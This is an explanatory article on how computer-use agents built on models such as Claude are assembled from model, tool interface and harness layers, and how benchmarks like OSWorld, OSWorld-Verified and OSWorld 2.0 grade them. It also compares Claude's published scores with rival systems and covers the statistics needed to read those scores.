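# Computer-use agents built on commercial models: Claude's results, and how vendor scores compare with research systems

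## What is a computer-use agent, and which of its parts earn the score?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The user types an instruction in ordinary language, such as a request to fill in a form from a spreadsheet, and the agent carries it out in the same windows and menus a person would use. Programmers usually automate software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send commands to another, but some programs have no API and can only be operated through the screen. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, uses the screen as a fallback in its own desktop product. Claude may start clicking and typing when it has no connector or tool for the job, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*.

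Anthropic released its first model that could use a computer, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in October 2024. OpenAI and Google now sell models that do the same, and research groups publish their own models as well as software that builds on the commercial ones. People compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a check at the end of each. A popular benchmark is OSWorld, which has 369 tasks on a Linux desktop. Published scores are usually listed under a model's name, but a model by itself only produces text. Other software has to carry out the clicks and keystrokes, and that software also affects the score.

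### One task as a loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the current developer documentation, gives an example in which Claude is asked to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The developer's program sends Claude this instruction and a list of the actions it may request. Claude asks for a screenshot, and the program captures and returns one. Claude then writes a sentence about opening the web browser and requests a left click at (512, 742), measured in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot, followed by a new screenshot. The program performs the click on the machine and returns the new image. Later Claude clicks again, types "pictures of cats" and asks for another screenshot. The exchange continues until Claude replies without requesting an action, which the program treats as the end of the task. The sample code also stops after ten rounds to limit costs if the agent gets stuck.

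The model can reason in text before it acts. Older Anthropic documentation gives an example for the same cat picture, in which the model plans to take a screenshot to see what is on the desktop, look for a browser, find an image and save it. The model receives nothing between screenshots. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the research post that accompanied the 2024 release, compared this to a flipbook and warned that Claude could miss a notification that appears only briefly.

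*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) models the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent that acts without full knowledge of its surroundings. At step t the computer is in a state s(t), which covers every file and setting on it. The agent gets only an observation o(t), such as a screenshot, and chooses an action a(t). A transition function T gives the next state, s(t+1) = T(s(t), a(t)). The loop stops when the agent outputs DONE, when it outputs FAIL because it judges the task impossible, or when it reaches a step limit, which was 15 in the paper's experiments. A reward function then returns a number between 0 and 1. For a feasible task, that number depends on the state of the machine, so outputting DONE earns nothing by itself.

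### The layers under one number

In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write an agent as H[M], a harness H applied to a model M, with the computer outside both. The harness is the software around the model. They describe it as turning raw signals from the computer into observations, selecting which instructions and history the model receives, deciding when to retry or stop, converting the model's proposals into real operations, keeping a memory, and enforcing permissions and budgets. They also include the tool interface, which is the list of actions the model may request and the format of each request. With commercial models, it makes sense to treat the tool interface as a separate layer because the vendor designs it. For example, the format of Claude's computer tool is built into the model, and developers cannot change it. That makes four layers: model, tool interface,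 harness and computer.

The model accounts for a large share of the score. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used *CUA-Lite*, an open platform for running such agents, to test several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models on OSWorld with harnesses that share most of their code. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 23.6% and the larger, newer Qwen3.8-27B scored 59.2%, a gap so large that it is hard to attribute to anything but the model.

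The harness can also change a score a lot, though some of the clearest figures come from programming benchmarks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on *SWE-bench Pro*, a set of software-repair tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. It is uncertain how far this carries over to desktop work, but a desktop harness has at least as many ways to raise or lower a score. Some harnesses even do a little of the agent's job. The test harness in *OpenComputer* (2026), for example, tries to save the file after the agent stops, in applications where an unsaved file would otherwise fail the check.

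Researchers also can't measure a harness's effect once and subtract it from every score. Zhang and colleagues tested each of four harnesses with several models, on tasks that did not include desktop benchmarks, and found that the ranking of the harnesses changed with the model and the benchmark. Anthropic's advice on screenshots shows how this can happen. Each screenshot takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units in which a model reads its input, so a long task fills the model's working memory. *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (Anthropic, May 2026) suggested deleting old screenshots in batches and keeping the last three. Anthropic now advises against this for newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, because deleting a screenshot invalidates the model's record of all the reasoning that came after it. A harness that worked well with Opus 4.6 could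 therefore make its successor perform worse.

The computer an agent operates affects its score less, at least when the computer is reproduced carefully. OSWorld runs in a virtual machine, a complete simulated computer. Zhou and colleagues rebuilt its desktop in a container, a lighter kind of sandbox, and ran 13 models in both with the same 332 tasks, harnesses and graders. Scores differed by 2.7 points on average and by 5.0 at most. Some of that difference may be chance, since an agent's results can vary between runs, but it is enough to reverse the order of two closely ranked systems on a leaderboard.

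### Claude's tools, 2024 to 2026

Most actions need a location, and finding the exact place on the screen that an instruction refers to is called grounding. In 2024 Anthropic trained Claude to count pixels from the edge of the screenshot to the target, and described accurate counting as critical to the whole skill. The first tool, computer_20241022 (the digits are its date), was a single tool with an action field. Anthropic's later documentation lists five actions that every version supports: take a screenshot, move the mouse, left-click, type text and press a key.

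The January 2025 version added scrolling by a set amount, dragging, the other mouse buttons, and double and triple clicks. It also let Claude press and release the mouse button as separate actions, which Anthropic said made selecting spreadsheet cells more reliable. Claude could now also hold down a key or wait for a slow program to load.

The November 2025 version added an optional zoom to help Claude see small details on large screens. Models accept images only up to a limit, 1.15 megapixels for the Claude 4.6 family and 3.75 for Opus 4.7, so the harness has to shrink screenshots of large screens. Anthropic calculated that a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 4K display shrinks to about 5 pixels in a 1280 by 720 screenshot, which makes it easy to miss. Zoom returns one region of the screen at full resolution, so Claude can read small text or find the checkbox, but it still has to give its click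 in the coordinates of the full screenshot.

If the harness shrinks the screenshot, it must also scale the model's click coordinates back up to match the real screen. Suppose the screen measures 1920 by 1080 and the screenshot 1280 by 720. A button at the centre of the screen appears to the model at (640, 360), and the harness must multiply both numbers by 1.5 to click at (960, 540). Without this conversion, every click lands too far up and to the left, and the model scores poorly even if its grounding is perfect. The harnesses in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents' speed, convert the coordinates wherever they resize screenshots.

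The current version, computer_toolset_20260801, replaces the single tool with 17, one for each action, and turns zoom on by default. Its main new feature is batching, which lets Claude request a click, some typing and a screenshot in one reply instead of making a separate call to the model for each. This saves time. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* quotes a customer that cut its longest insurance-claims workflow from 32 minutes to 13, though this is only one customer, and Anthropic chose it. Batching also carries a risk, because Claude plans the later actions before seeing the results of the earlier ones. The harness must stop at the first action that fails, but a click on the wrong button doesn't count as a failure, so the text that follows goes to the wrong place.

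Testers can't always change the model while keeping the same tool. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Opus 5.5 rejects the November 2025 tool on Anthropic's own API. Adding Opus 5.5 to a comparison that ran an older Claude with that tool therefore changes both the model and the tool. To change only the model, a tester can rerun the older Claude with the new toolset or use Amazon's cloud service, where Opus 5.5 still accepts the old tool.

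### Pixels, text or code

Claude's computer tool works from screenshots and coordinates alone. An agent can also read the accessibility tree, a text description of on-screen elements that operating systems provide for screen readers and similar aids. OSWorld makes the tree available to any agent, but Anthropic supplied only screenshots when it tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OSWorld in 2024, according to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*.

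Anthropic's separate tool for web pages does use such a tree. In the sample from Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the model receives lines such as `link "Getting started" [ref_2]`. It can then issue a click on `ref_2`, and the harness finds the element. This removes most of the grounding problem for the model, and the reference still works if the layout shifts. It does not work for content that the tree leaves out, such as a drawing canvas or a remote desktop inside the page, where Claude has to work from pixels instead. *Tactile* (2026) reports a gain from a similar change on Mac tasks. Its tool layer acts on named elements where it can and otherwise uses coordinates. Adding it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, raised the success rate from 41.1% to 50.0%.

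A coding action skips the screen. The agent runs a shell command or a short program, and the harness returns the text output. The agent in *HybridCUA* (2026) can click or run a command at each step, and after a command it gets both the output and a new screenshot. Epoch AI, a research group, went through OSWorld task by task and judged that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in a further 30%. For example, one task asks the agent to fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value above it, which a few lines of Python can do in place of a long series of clicks. Epoch AI also found that systems with code tools scored considerably higher on the official leaderboard, although those systems may differ in other ways.

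An agent that works through commands needs the right commands to be available. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 440 desktop tasks, either through the screen or through a fixed library of commands for each application, and did not let them write their own code. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 55.9% through the screen and 24.3% through the commands, but the library covered only 37.6% of what the graders checked. After the researchers added the missing commands, the best command-line agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. The model was the same before and after, so the 21-point gain came from the interface. The researchers used the graders' requirements to decide which commands to add, so 69.3% is an upper limit and not a fair score.

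### Three kinds of system

Leaderboards list different kinds of system together, which the official *OSWorld* website sorts into three categories. A general model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, can use computers as one of its many abilities. A specialised model, such as UI-TARS or EvoCUA, is trained specifically to operate computers. An agentic framework arranges one or more models into a workflow, commonly with a general model as the planner and another model as the grounder, which turns an instruction like "click the Save button" into coordinates. These categories don't indicate whether a model is commercial. The Qwen models, for example, are general, but anyone can download them.

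The distinction between a general model and a framework is not sharp. A general model also needs a harness before it can click on anything, and vendors have begun to build framework-like features into their products. For example, Anthropic's advisor tool, in beta in May 2026, lets a cheaper Claude model operate the computer and consult a stronger one for plans within a single request.

If a framework built on Claude scores several points above Anthropic's published figure for the same model, it may plan better or have a better grounder. It may also have been allowed to run code where Anthropic's test allowed only clicks, or been given a larger step budget or more than one attempt at each task. The two scores alone are not enough to tell which of these differences explain the gap.

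## How does a benchmark turn a session at a computer into a number?

OSWorld stores each task as a short text file containing the steps that prepare the computer, the instruction to the agent and the check that determines whether the agent succeeded. *OSWorld Task Examples Explanation*, the benchmark's guide for developers, prints one in full. The task in that file is to save the web page on the screen to the desktop as a PDF, without margins and under the default filename.

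### One task, from setup to grade

Before the agent sees anything, a setup program starts Chrome with a debugging port, which lets another program inspect the browser from outside the virtual machine. The setup program also opens a blog post by the AI researcher Lilian Weng. Xie and colleagues explain in *OSWorld* that they prepared tasks this way because people often want help when they are already partway through something.

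The agent then works through its loop of screenshots and actions. When it stops, the grader (the script or model that decides whether a task was done) fetches one file from the desktop, named `LLM Powered Autonomous Agents _ Lil'Log.pdf`. It makes its own PDF from the same web address and passes both files to a function called `compare_pdfs`. The agent gets the same credit for the same file whether it used the menu, a keyboard shortcut or, if its harness allows it, a shell command. Some older benchmarks compared the agent's actions with a recorded demonstration, which penalises agents that complete the task correctly in a different way.

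Checking the result can also go wrong, because the grader looks for a fixed filename and the web page can change. If Weng renamed the post, Chrome would presumably suggest a different filename, and the grader would miss the PDF even if the agent had followed the instruction perfectly. The task file lists the chance of such a change as "medium".

Many tasks leave no new file behind. Steel, which publishes a leaderboard of agents, quotes an OSWorld task to turn on Chrome's "Do Not Track" feature, for which the grader has to check the browser's state. OSWorld uses a getter to retrieve information from the machine and a metric to evaluate it. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the getter retrieves Chrome's cookie data and the metric checks that Amazon's are gone. If the agent has to draft an email without sending it, the grader reads the text of the open window through the accessibility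 tree. A few answers change from day to day, such as the number of citations a researcher has, so the grader looks up the current value when it marks the task.

Thirty of the tasks have no solution, because the instruction asks for a feature that the program has dropped or never had. The agent gets full marks on these for outputting FAIL. An agent that immediately output FAIL on every task would therefore have scored about 8% on the original benchmark, a higher score than 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024.

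The benchmark's score is the average of these grades. People call it a success rate, which is slightly inexact because some graders give partial credit. The best agent in the 2024 paper scored 12.24%, which doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of 369 (45 tasks would be 12.20%). The difference between the average grade and the share of tasks fully completed is small enough to ignore in most comparisons.

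### How many tasks are in the set?

Of OSWorld's 369 tasks, 268 involve one application and 101 involve several. The applications include Chrome, the LibreOffice office programs, the image editor GIMP and the email program Thunderbird. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours building the tasks and wrote 134 different grading functions. Most tasks need fewer than ten steps, according to Epoch AI's review, *OSWorld*. One of these is to make a copy of the last two slides in a presentation.

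Xie and colleagues chose Ubuntu Linux for OSWorld, partly because Windows and macOS raise licensing problems. A high OSWorld score is therefore direct evidence only about the Linux desktop and the programs on it. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), a separate benchmark, uses the same framework for tasks on Windows, which is much more common in offices.

Many published *OSWorld* scores cover 361 tasks instead of 369. The other eight use Google Drive and often fail before the agent has done anything. One of them, according to a copy of the task files on Hugging Face (a site for sharing models and data), requires the agent to upload images to a Drive folder called "figures". The setup program must first connect to Drive and delete any existing folder with that name. If Google refuses the connection, perhaps because the tester's network address has changed, the task can't start properly. According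 to the benchmark's official website, testers may either repair the eight tasks by hand or leave them out, and should state which they did.

Keeping or excluding the eight Drive tasks can change a score by more than a percentage point. If an agent completes 300 of the other 361 tasks, it scores 83.1% with the Drive tasks excluded. If the tester keeps them and all eight break during setup, the score falls to 81.3% (300 of 369).

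Some versions leave out far more. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, has its own edition of *OSWorld*, which supports only 246 of the 369 tasks, according to its documentation. Scores from that edition therefore come from a substantially different test with the same name.

### Who set the human baseline?

Humans completed 267 of OSWorld's 369 tasks, a score of 72.36%. They were computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or the particular programs before. They took a median of 112 seconds per task. Their scores varied little by type of software, from 70.5% on everyday programs such as Chrome to 75% on operating-system tasks.

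The computer science students failed more than a quarter of these short tasks, probably in part because the software was unfamiliar. Faulty tasks may explain other failures, because Xie and colleagues ran the study on the original 2024 version of the benchmark, before its maintainers repaired hundreds of problems. When the maintainers released the repaired tasks in July 2025, they still quoted the students' score "from our original study". The students might well have scored higher on the repaired tasks, since the new graders accept more correct answers.

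A model that scores above 72% has beaten the score that first-time users of the software got on an older edition of the test. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' table, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on 1 August 2026, well above that baseline. This isn't evidence that Fable 5 is better at spreadsheets than someone who uses them every day, because the baseline study didn't include daily users.

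### What did the July 2025 repair change?

XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, spent more than 400 hours checking the benchmark's tasks before releasing them in April 2024. But fifteen months later it had collected about 300 reports of problems, several of them from companies whose models the benchmark tests, including Anthropic, OpenAI and ByteDance. About ten people spent roughly two months repairing the benchmark. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the repairs in detail.

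Some tasks had broken over time. Shopping sites had begun to block automated visitors or show them a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Speedtest.net had removed the export button that one task depended on. The dates in some booking tasks had passed. The lab replaced some sites with similar ones, moved booking dates further ahead and routed some traffic through proxies to make blocking less likely.

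Other tasks had been faulty from the start. One was to join two spreadsheet files, but the instructions didn't specify what to do with the header rows, so several results were reasonable. Another was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, and an agent should have passed whether or not it changed the blank line between them. The annotators had marked one VS Code task as impossible because they had not thought of installing an extension.

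The lab mostly changed the graders rather than the instructions, to keep scores as continuous as possible. It made many graders more tolerant. For instance, a spreadsheet grader now ignores a missing dollar sign if the amount is right. Where an instruction was unclear, the lab added a file format, an exact path or a restriction such as using only built-in features.

It also moved the tests to Amazon's cloud, where it can run up to 50 virtual machines at once and finish in minutes instead of more than ten hours. But slow machines can make a task fail even when the agent has done nothing wrong. LibreOffice, for example, at first took a minute to open on the new machines, and some setup steps pressed keys that only worked if a document was already open. The lab therefore made the setup wait for programs to load and adjusted the delays between actions.

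Scores from before the repair therefore can't be compared with scores from after it. An agent that behaves in exactly the same way can now get a different mark, usually a higher one where the grader has become more tolerant. Adding the average effect to the old scores wouldn't fix this, because the size of the effect depends on which tasks an agent used to lose unfairly, and that differs between agents. There also wasn't a single old version to correct from. According to XLANG Lab, testers had been fixing problems privately, and some had modified tasks in ways that raised their scores. The lab tells users to compare new results only with other new results.

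The repaired set is called OSWorld-Verified, but it replaced the old tasks in the same repository, and many people still write "OSWorld". Readers therefore need the date of an "OSWorld" score to tell which version it refers to. Even then, the exact version can be unclear, because the maintainers update the benchmark continuously, according to Epoch AI.

### A "verified" score that nobody has verified

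The "Verified" in OSWorld-Verified refers to the tasks, not the scores. A company can download the tasks, run its own model in its own harness and publish a vendor-reported OSWorld-Verified score that no outsider has checked.

The maintainers also use "verified" for results on their leaderboard, so the confusion is understandable. To get such a result, a developer normally hands over the agent's code and the maintainers run it themselves. According to the website, a "trusted institution" may instead send in its monitoring data and records of the agent's actions. In that case, the maintainers inspect the run but don't necessarily repeat it.

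Steel warns that public rankings list self-reported and verified results side by side. The maintainers' table, at least in Yutori's copy, lists the step budget (the limit on actions per task), the number of runs, and whether the agent could read the accessibility tree, use code or make several attempts. The 86.0% for Fable 5, for example, comes from a single run with up to 100 steps and none of those extra permissions. When a product announcement gives only a percentage, readers have to find these details themselves.

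### OSWorld 2.0

By 2026 the strongest agents were completing most of OSWorld's tasks, which made the benchmark less useful for telling them apart. In June, XLANG Lab and its collaborators released a separate, much harder benchmark, OSWorld 2.0 (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the tasks in the first benchmark.

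Those hours are estimates. Two annotators each gave a time range for every task, and the researchers took the midpoint of each range and then the geometric mean of the two midpoints. If one annotator chose one to two hours and the other chose two to five, the midpoints would be 90 and 210 minutes, and the task would count as about 137 minutes. The estimates are coarse, but these tasks clearly take longer than the two-minute ones in the original.

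In one task, the agent must file an expense claim for a trip to a conference and a talk at Stanford. It has to find the account codes in a policy document, collect receipts from an inbox and compare them with bank charges. It also has to find an employee number that appears only in a claim the user submitted earlier. In the run Yuan and colleagues describe, the agent took 493 steps across five applications. It wrote a short program to assemble the attachments, filled in five expense lines and submitted the claim. It scored 0.76 out of 1 because it got some details of the daily allowance wrong and left out a few images.

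The inbox, the bank and the expense system in this task are imitations. The researchers built or hosted 31 websites for the benchmark, such as MailHub and VaultBank, so they could set the starting contents and read the final state directly. Controlling the sites protects the tasks from the redesigns and bot filters that damaged the first OSWorld, although agents can still search the real web. It also lets the researchers change a task while the agent is working. In one purchasing task, a manager sends new messages that raise the budget and change the approved supplier. Other tasks include a simulated user, a language model that answers the agent's questions from a limited set of facts.

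Tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints each, and the grader tests them in no fixed order against the computer's final state. Scripts test most of them. A language model judges the rest, such as whether an email suits its context, by answering yes-or-no questions from a checklist. These judgements make up 11.53% of the total score, and no more than half of the score for any one task.

The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both the judge and the simulated user, which may look like a conflict of interest because the benchmark ranks Claude models. They chose it because it agreed with human decisions on 98.5% of checkpoints across 20 tasks, the highest rate of the four judges they compared. Other teams sometimes use a different judge. The test of *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), an agentic framework, used Alibaba's qwen3.7-plus as the agent, judge and simulated user.

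OSWorld 2.0 also handles corrections more carefully than its predecessor did. Each release has a dated label, such as v2026.06.24, and fixed versions of the tasks, websites, code and virtual machine. When the researchers correct something, they publish a new release and leave the old one unchanged. Testers can therefore state exactly which release they used, and the researchers tell them to compare results only within the same release.

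### Success rate and partial score

A long task with many checkpoints needs a rule for turning them into a grade, and OSWorld 2.0 uses two. Give each checkpoint k of task i a weight w(i,k), so that the weights of each task add up to 1. Let c(i,k) be 1 if the final state satisfies the checkpoint and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's score on the task is then

score(i) = Σ w(i,k) × c(i,k), summed over all checkpoints of task i.

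For a benchmark with N tasks,

partial score = (1/N) × Σ score(i), summed over all tasks,

success rate = (number of tasks with score(i) = 1) / N.

The success rate, which the OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard calls "binary accuracy", is the paper's primary measure. It gives no credit for a partly finished task. If every task had 27 equally weighted checkpoints and an agent satisfied 26 of them each time, its partial score would be about 96% and its success rate would be 0%. An agent that finished half the tasks perfectly and satisfied no checkpoints on the rest would score 50% on both measures. The partial score can never be lower than the success rate, so an unusually high figure for OSWorld 2.0 may be a partial score.

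Partial scores and success rates can rank agents differently. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, where agents could request several actions at once, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly equal partial scores, at 49.5% and 48.9%, but Opus 4.7 finished more tasks, with a success rate of 18.2% against 13.0%.

Both measures have drawbacks. The success rate counts the expense claim that scored 0.76 as a failure, the same as if the agent had never opened the inbox. That seems harsh when only some images are missing, though an employer might reject the claim for that reason. The partial score gives credit for the work done, which helps in comparing weak agents that finish almost no tasks, but a claim that is three-quarters complete may be useless to the person who needs the money.

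We can use an agent's success rate and partial score to work out how it did on the tasks it failed to finish. The *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard page from Snorkel AI, which supported the benchmark, lists Claude Opus 5 with a success rate of 44.33% and a partial score of 77.67%. The finished tasks contribute 44.33 points to the partial score. The other 33.34 points come from the remaining 55.67% of tasks, so Opus 5 averaged about 60% on those.

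These results also imply that Opus 5's mistakes are concentrated in certain tasks. If it had an independent 77.67% chance of passing each of a task's 27 checkpoints, it would finish only about 0.1% of tasks (0.7767^27), but it finished more than 40%. Even a 95% chance on each checkpoint would give only about 25%. Mistakes can cluster because some tasks are much harder than others, and because an agent that misunderstands a task early on can lose many checkpoints at once.

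A success rate also depends on how many tasks it covers. Opus 5's 44.33% doesn't match any whole number of tasks out of 108, since 47 would be 43.52% and 48 would be 44.44%. The most likely explanation is that some tasks received no score and were left out of the calculation. This happened in the original paper, where one table gives Opus 4.7 a result of 15 out of 107 because one task had no score. For Opus 5, 43 out of 97 would give 44.33%, and counting the 11 missing tasks as failures would lower that to 39.8%. The page doesn't give the number of scored tasks, so this is only an inference.

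One task counts for about 0.9 points on OSWorld 2.0 and about 0.3 points on the 361-task version of OSWorld-Verified. A single grading error barely changes the partial score, but it can cause a completed task to be marked as failed. Both benchmarks still have such errors, which matter most when two agents are only a few tasks apart.

### Locating elements and using live websites

Two other benchmarks often appear beside OSWorld in model announcements, although they measure different things. *ScreenSpot-Pro*, by Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), tests only grounding. The model gets a single screenshot, not a session, and must give the location of the item an instruction refers to, as a point on the screen. The answer is correct if the point falls inside a box that annotators drew around the item.

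ScreenSpot-Pro is difficult because its screenshots show professional software at high resolution, where a target can be very small. They cover 23 applications on three operating systems, according to *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025), and include programs for engineering, video production and data analysis. A high score shows that a model can find the button it has been told to find. A score of 80% does not imply that the model could finish 80% of real tasks, because in those it also has to work out which button it needs and notice if pressing it had the wrong effect.

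Online-Mind2Web, which Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *An Illusion of Progress?*, tests agents on 300 whole tasks across 136 real websites. OSWorld's grading methods mostly don't apply, because the testers can't set up a shopping site's database before a session or inspect it afterwards. Xue and colleagues had people judge the agents' work. They also built an automatic judge, a model that picks out the most important screenshots from a session and uses them to decide whether the agent succeeded. Its verdicts agreed with human ones more often than those of earlier automatic methods did.

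The harness affects these scores too. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran Claude Sonnet 4 on Online-Mind2Web in two harnesses, and it scored 36.7% in one and 40.0% in the other. Live websites can also change between tests, a problem OSWorld 2.0 avoids by using imitations. A shop can redesign its checkout page or start blocking automated visitors, so two models tested a few months apart may have faced different versions of the same task.

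## What has Claude scored, and how does it compare with its rivals?

Anthropic's published OSWorld scores for Claude rose from 14.9% in October 2024 to 85.0% in June 2026. Its later announcements use the harder OSWorld 2.0 and a newer version, OSWorld 2.1, on which Claude Fable 5.2 has a partial score of 89.3%. Some of the scores published by OpenAI, Alibaba and other developers are within a few points of Claude's. The rise in Claude's scores is too large to be a result of how the tests were run. The ranking of the leading models is much less certain, because the companies test in different ways and the gaps between models are often only a handful of tasks.

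### Two scores for one model

At launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of OSWorld tasks with 15 steps per task, the standard limit at the time, and 22% with a prompt Anthropic had optimised and a limit of 50 steps.

Anthropic also reported percentages for each type of software, converted here to numbers of tasks. Claude completed 55 of the 369 tasks in the shorter test and 81 in the longer one. Most of the gain came from office programs, where it went from 9 to 21 of the 117 tasks, and from professional software, where it went from 12 to 20 of 49. On the 101 tasks that involve several applications, it improved only from 8 to 11, while the students in the human baseline study completed 73% of them.

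On operating-system tasks, Claude did worse with more steps, falling from 13 to 10 out of 24. The drop is probably due to chance, because Anthropic's 95% confidence intervals for this category are about 40 percentage points wide. Anthropic changed the prompt and the step limit together, so its results don't show how much each contributed to the overall gain.

How fast Claude appears to have improved depends on whether its starting score is taken as 14.9% or 22%. GReverse, a technology site, wrote that Claude's ability to control computers had increased five-fold in 16 months, from 14.9% to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 72.5% in February 2026. From 22%, the increase is about 3.3-fold. Neither ratio is a good measure of improvement, because XLANG Lab repaired the tasks between the two dates and scores can't go above 100%.

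### From 28% to 85%

The table below gives Anthropic's scores in order. A separate row marks each change that means the scores above and below it should not be compared directly. R&D World (2026), a trade publication, compiled the figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 from Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany each model. The scores for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 come from Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a page that collects results from many sources. The figure for 3.7 Sonnet comes from GReverse.

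| Date | Model | Score | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15 steps | 14.9% | OSWorld, original tasks |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50 steps and a new prompt | 22.0% | OSWorld, original tasks |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.0% | OSWorld, original tasks |
| *July 2025* | *XLANG Lab repairs the tasks and graders* | | |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | OSWorld-Verified |
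| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | OSWorld-Verified |
| February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | OSWorld-Verified |
| *April 2026* | *Claude begins to accept larger screenshots* | | |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, at launch | 78.0% | OSWorld-Verified |
| *May 2026* | *Anthropic corrects its test harness* | | |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | OSWorld-Verified |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | OSWorld-Verified |

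The biggest jump, from 28.0% to 66.3%, is between scores from before and after the July 2025 repair. The scores are also several models apart, since Anthropic released Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in between. The benchmark's name does not always show which version was used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 at first called the test "OSWorld", and Anthropic changed every mention to "OSWorld-Verified" on 6 February. Anyone who copied the 72.7% score before then could easily have placed it in the same series as the 2024 results.

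Opus 4.7 has a higher image limit than Opus 4.6, so a harness could send it a full screenshot of an ordinary 1080p desktop, which had to be shrunk for Opus 4.6. This is a real improvement in the model, and users benefit from it. But the gain from 72.7% to 78.0% isn't evidence of better planning, because small text and buttons also became easier to see, which could explain the gain.

Two other changes in Opus 4.7 could affect test results. Anthropic added an "xhigh" effort level, between high and max, and said that the model reasons more at high effort, particularly late in a long task. The model also follows instructions more literally than its predecessor, so a prompt written for an older Claude model can produce unexpected results. Anthropic advised developers to adjust their prompts and harnesses. A tester who changes only the model may therefore underestimate Opus 4.7.

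Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 score 5.4 points apart, but Anthropic corrected its harness between the two figures, so the model change may account for only part of the gap.

Fable 5's scores can include some work by another model. Anthropic put classifiers on Fable 5 that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities. Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. OSWorld's tasks mostly involve spreadsheets, browsers and settings, so the effect on Fable 5's score of 85.0% is probably small. R&D World lists the same score for Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted.

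### How much of the rise belongs to the models?

Easier tests probably did not produce most of the rise. The July 2025 repair made many graders more tolerant, but weaker models still score poorly on the repaired tasks. Wizwand lists two of Alibaba's open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-235B and Qwen-3.5-9B, at 38.1% and 41.8%.

The scores from after the repair also rise steeply when considered alone. Opus 4.5 failed about a third of OSWorld-Verified in November 2025, and Opus 4.7 failed 22% in April 2026. That difference of about 42 tasks out of 361 is well beyond what one would expect from luck, and the harness correction can't explain it because it came later. By June, Fable 5 was failing 15%, though some of that last improvement came from the corrected harness.

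It's harder to say how fast Claude has been improving. The table has only three scores from before the repair, two of them for the same model, and no model has scores from both before and after it. A curve through all the rows would count the effect of the repair as progress by Claude. The slope near the top is also misleading, because an agent that already completes 85% of the tasks has at most 15 points left to gain. The room for improvement may be even smaller, since Epoch AI judged that about 10% of OSWorld's tasks have errors serious enough to invalidate them.

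R&D World's table shows an example of this crowding. It lists Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, at 85.4%. Its successor, Mythos 5, scored 85.0%, though Anthropic described it as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. The 0.4-point difference amounts to one or two tasks, which is too few to show which model is better at using computers.

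### Rivals on the same tasks

OpenAI reported 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified for GPT-5.5, according to R&D World's compilation of June 2026. That is 0.7 points above Opus 4.7 at its launch and 4.7 points below Opus 4.8. Alibaba reported 86.1% for Qwen3.8-Max, which is 1.1 points above Fable 5.

A lead of 1.1 points is about four tasks out of 361, and chance can easily produce that. For a benchmark of N tasks on which an agent succeeds with frequency p, the usual 95% margin is

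1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N).

With p = 0.149 and N = 369, the margin is 3.6 points, which matches the interval Anthropic published for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. With p = 0.85 and N = 361, it is 3.7 points. The margin exists because a different set of 361 equally reasonable tasks would have produced a different score. Averaging several runs makes each score steadier but doesn't remove this uncertainty, because every run uses the same tasks.

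Two models that attempt the same tasks tend to fail the same ones, so the difference between their scores is often more precise than their separate margins of error suggest. That difference depends only on the tasks where one model succeeds and the other fails. Suppose, for illustration, that there were 40 such tasks between Qwen3.8-Max and Fable 5, and that Qwen won 22 and Fable 18, which would give Qwen its four-task lead. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 64% of the time. The actual calculation would require both companies' results for each task.

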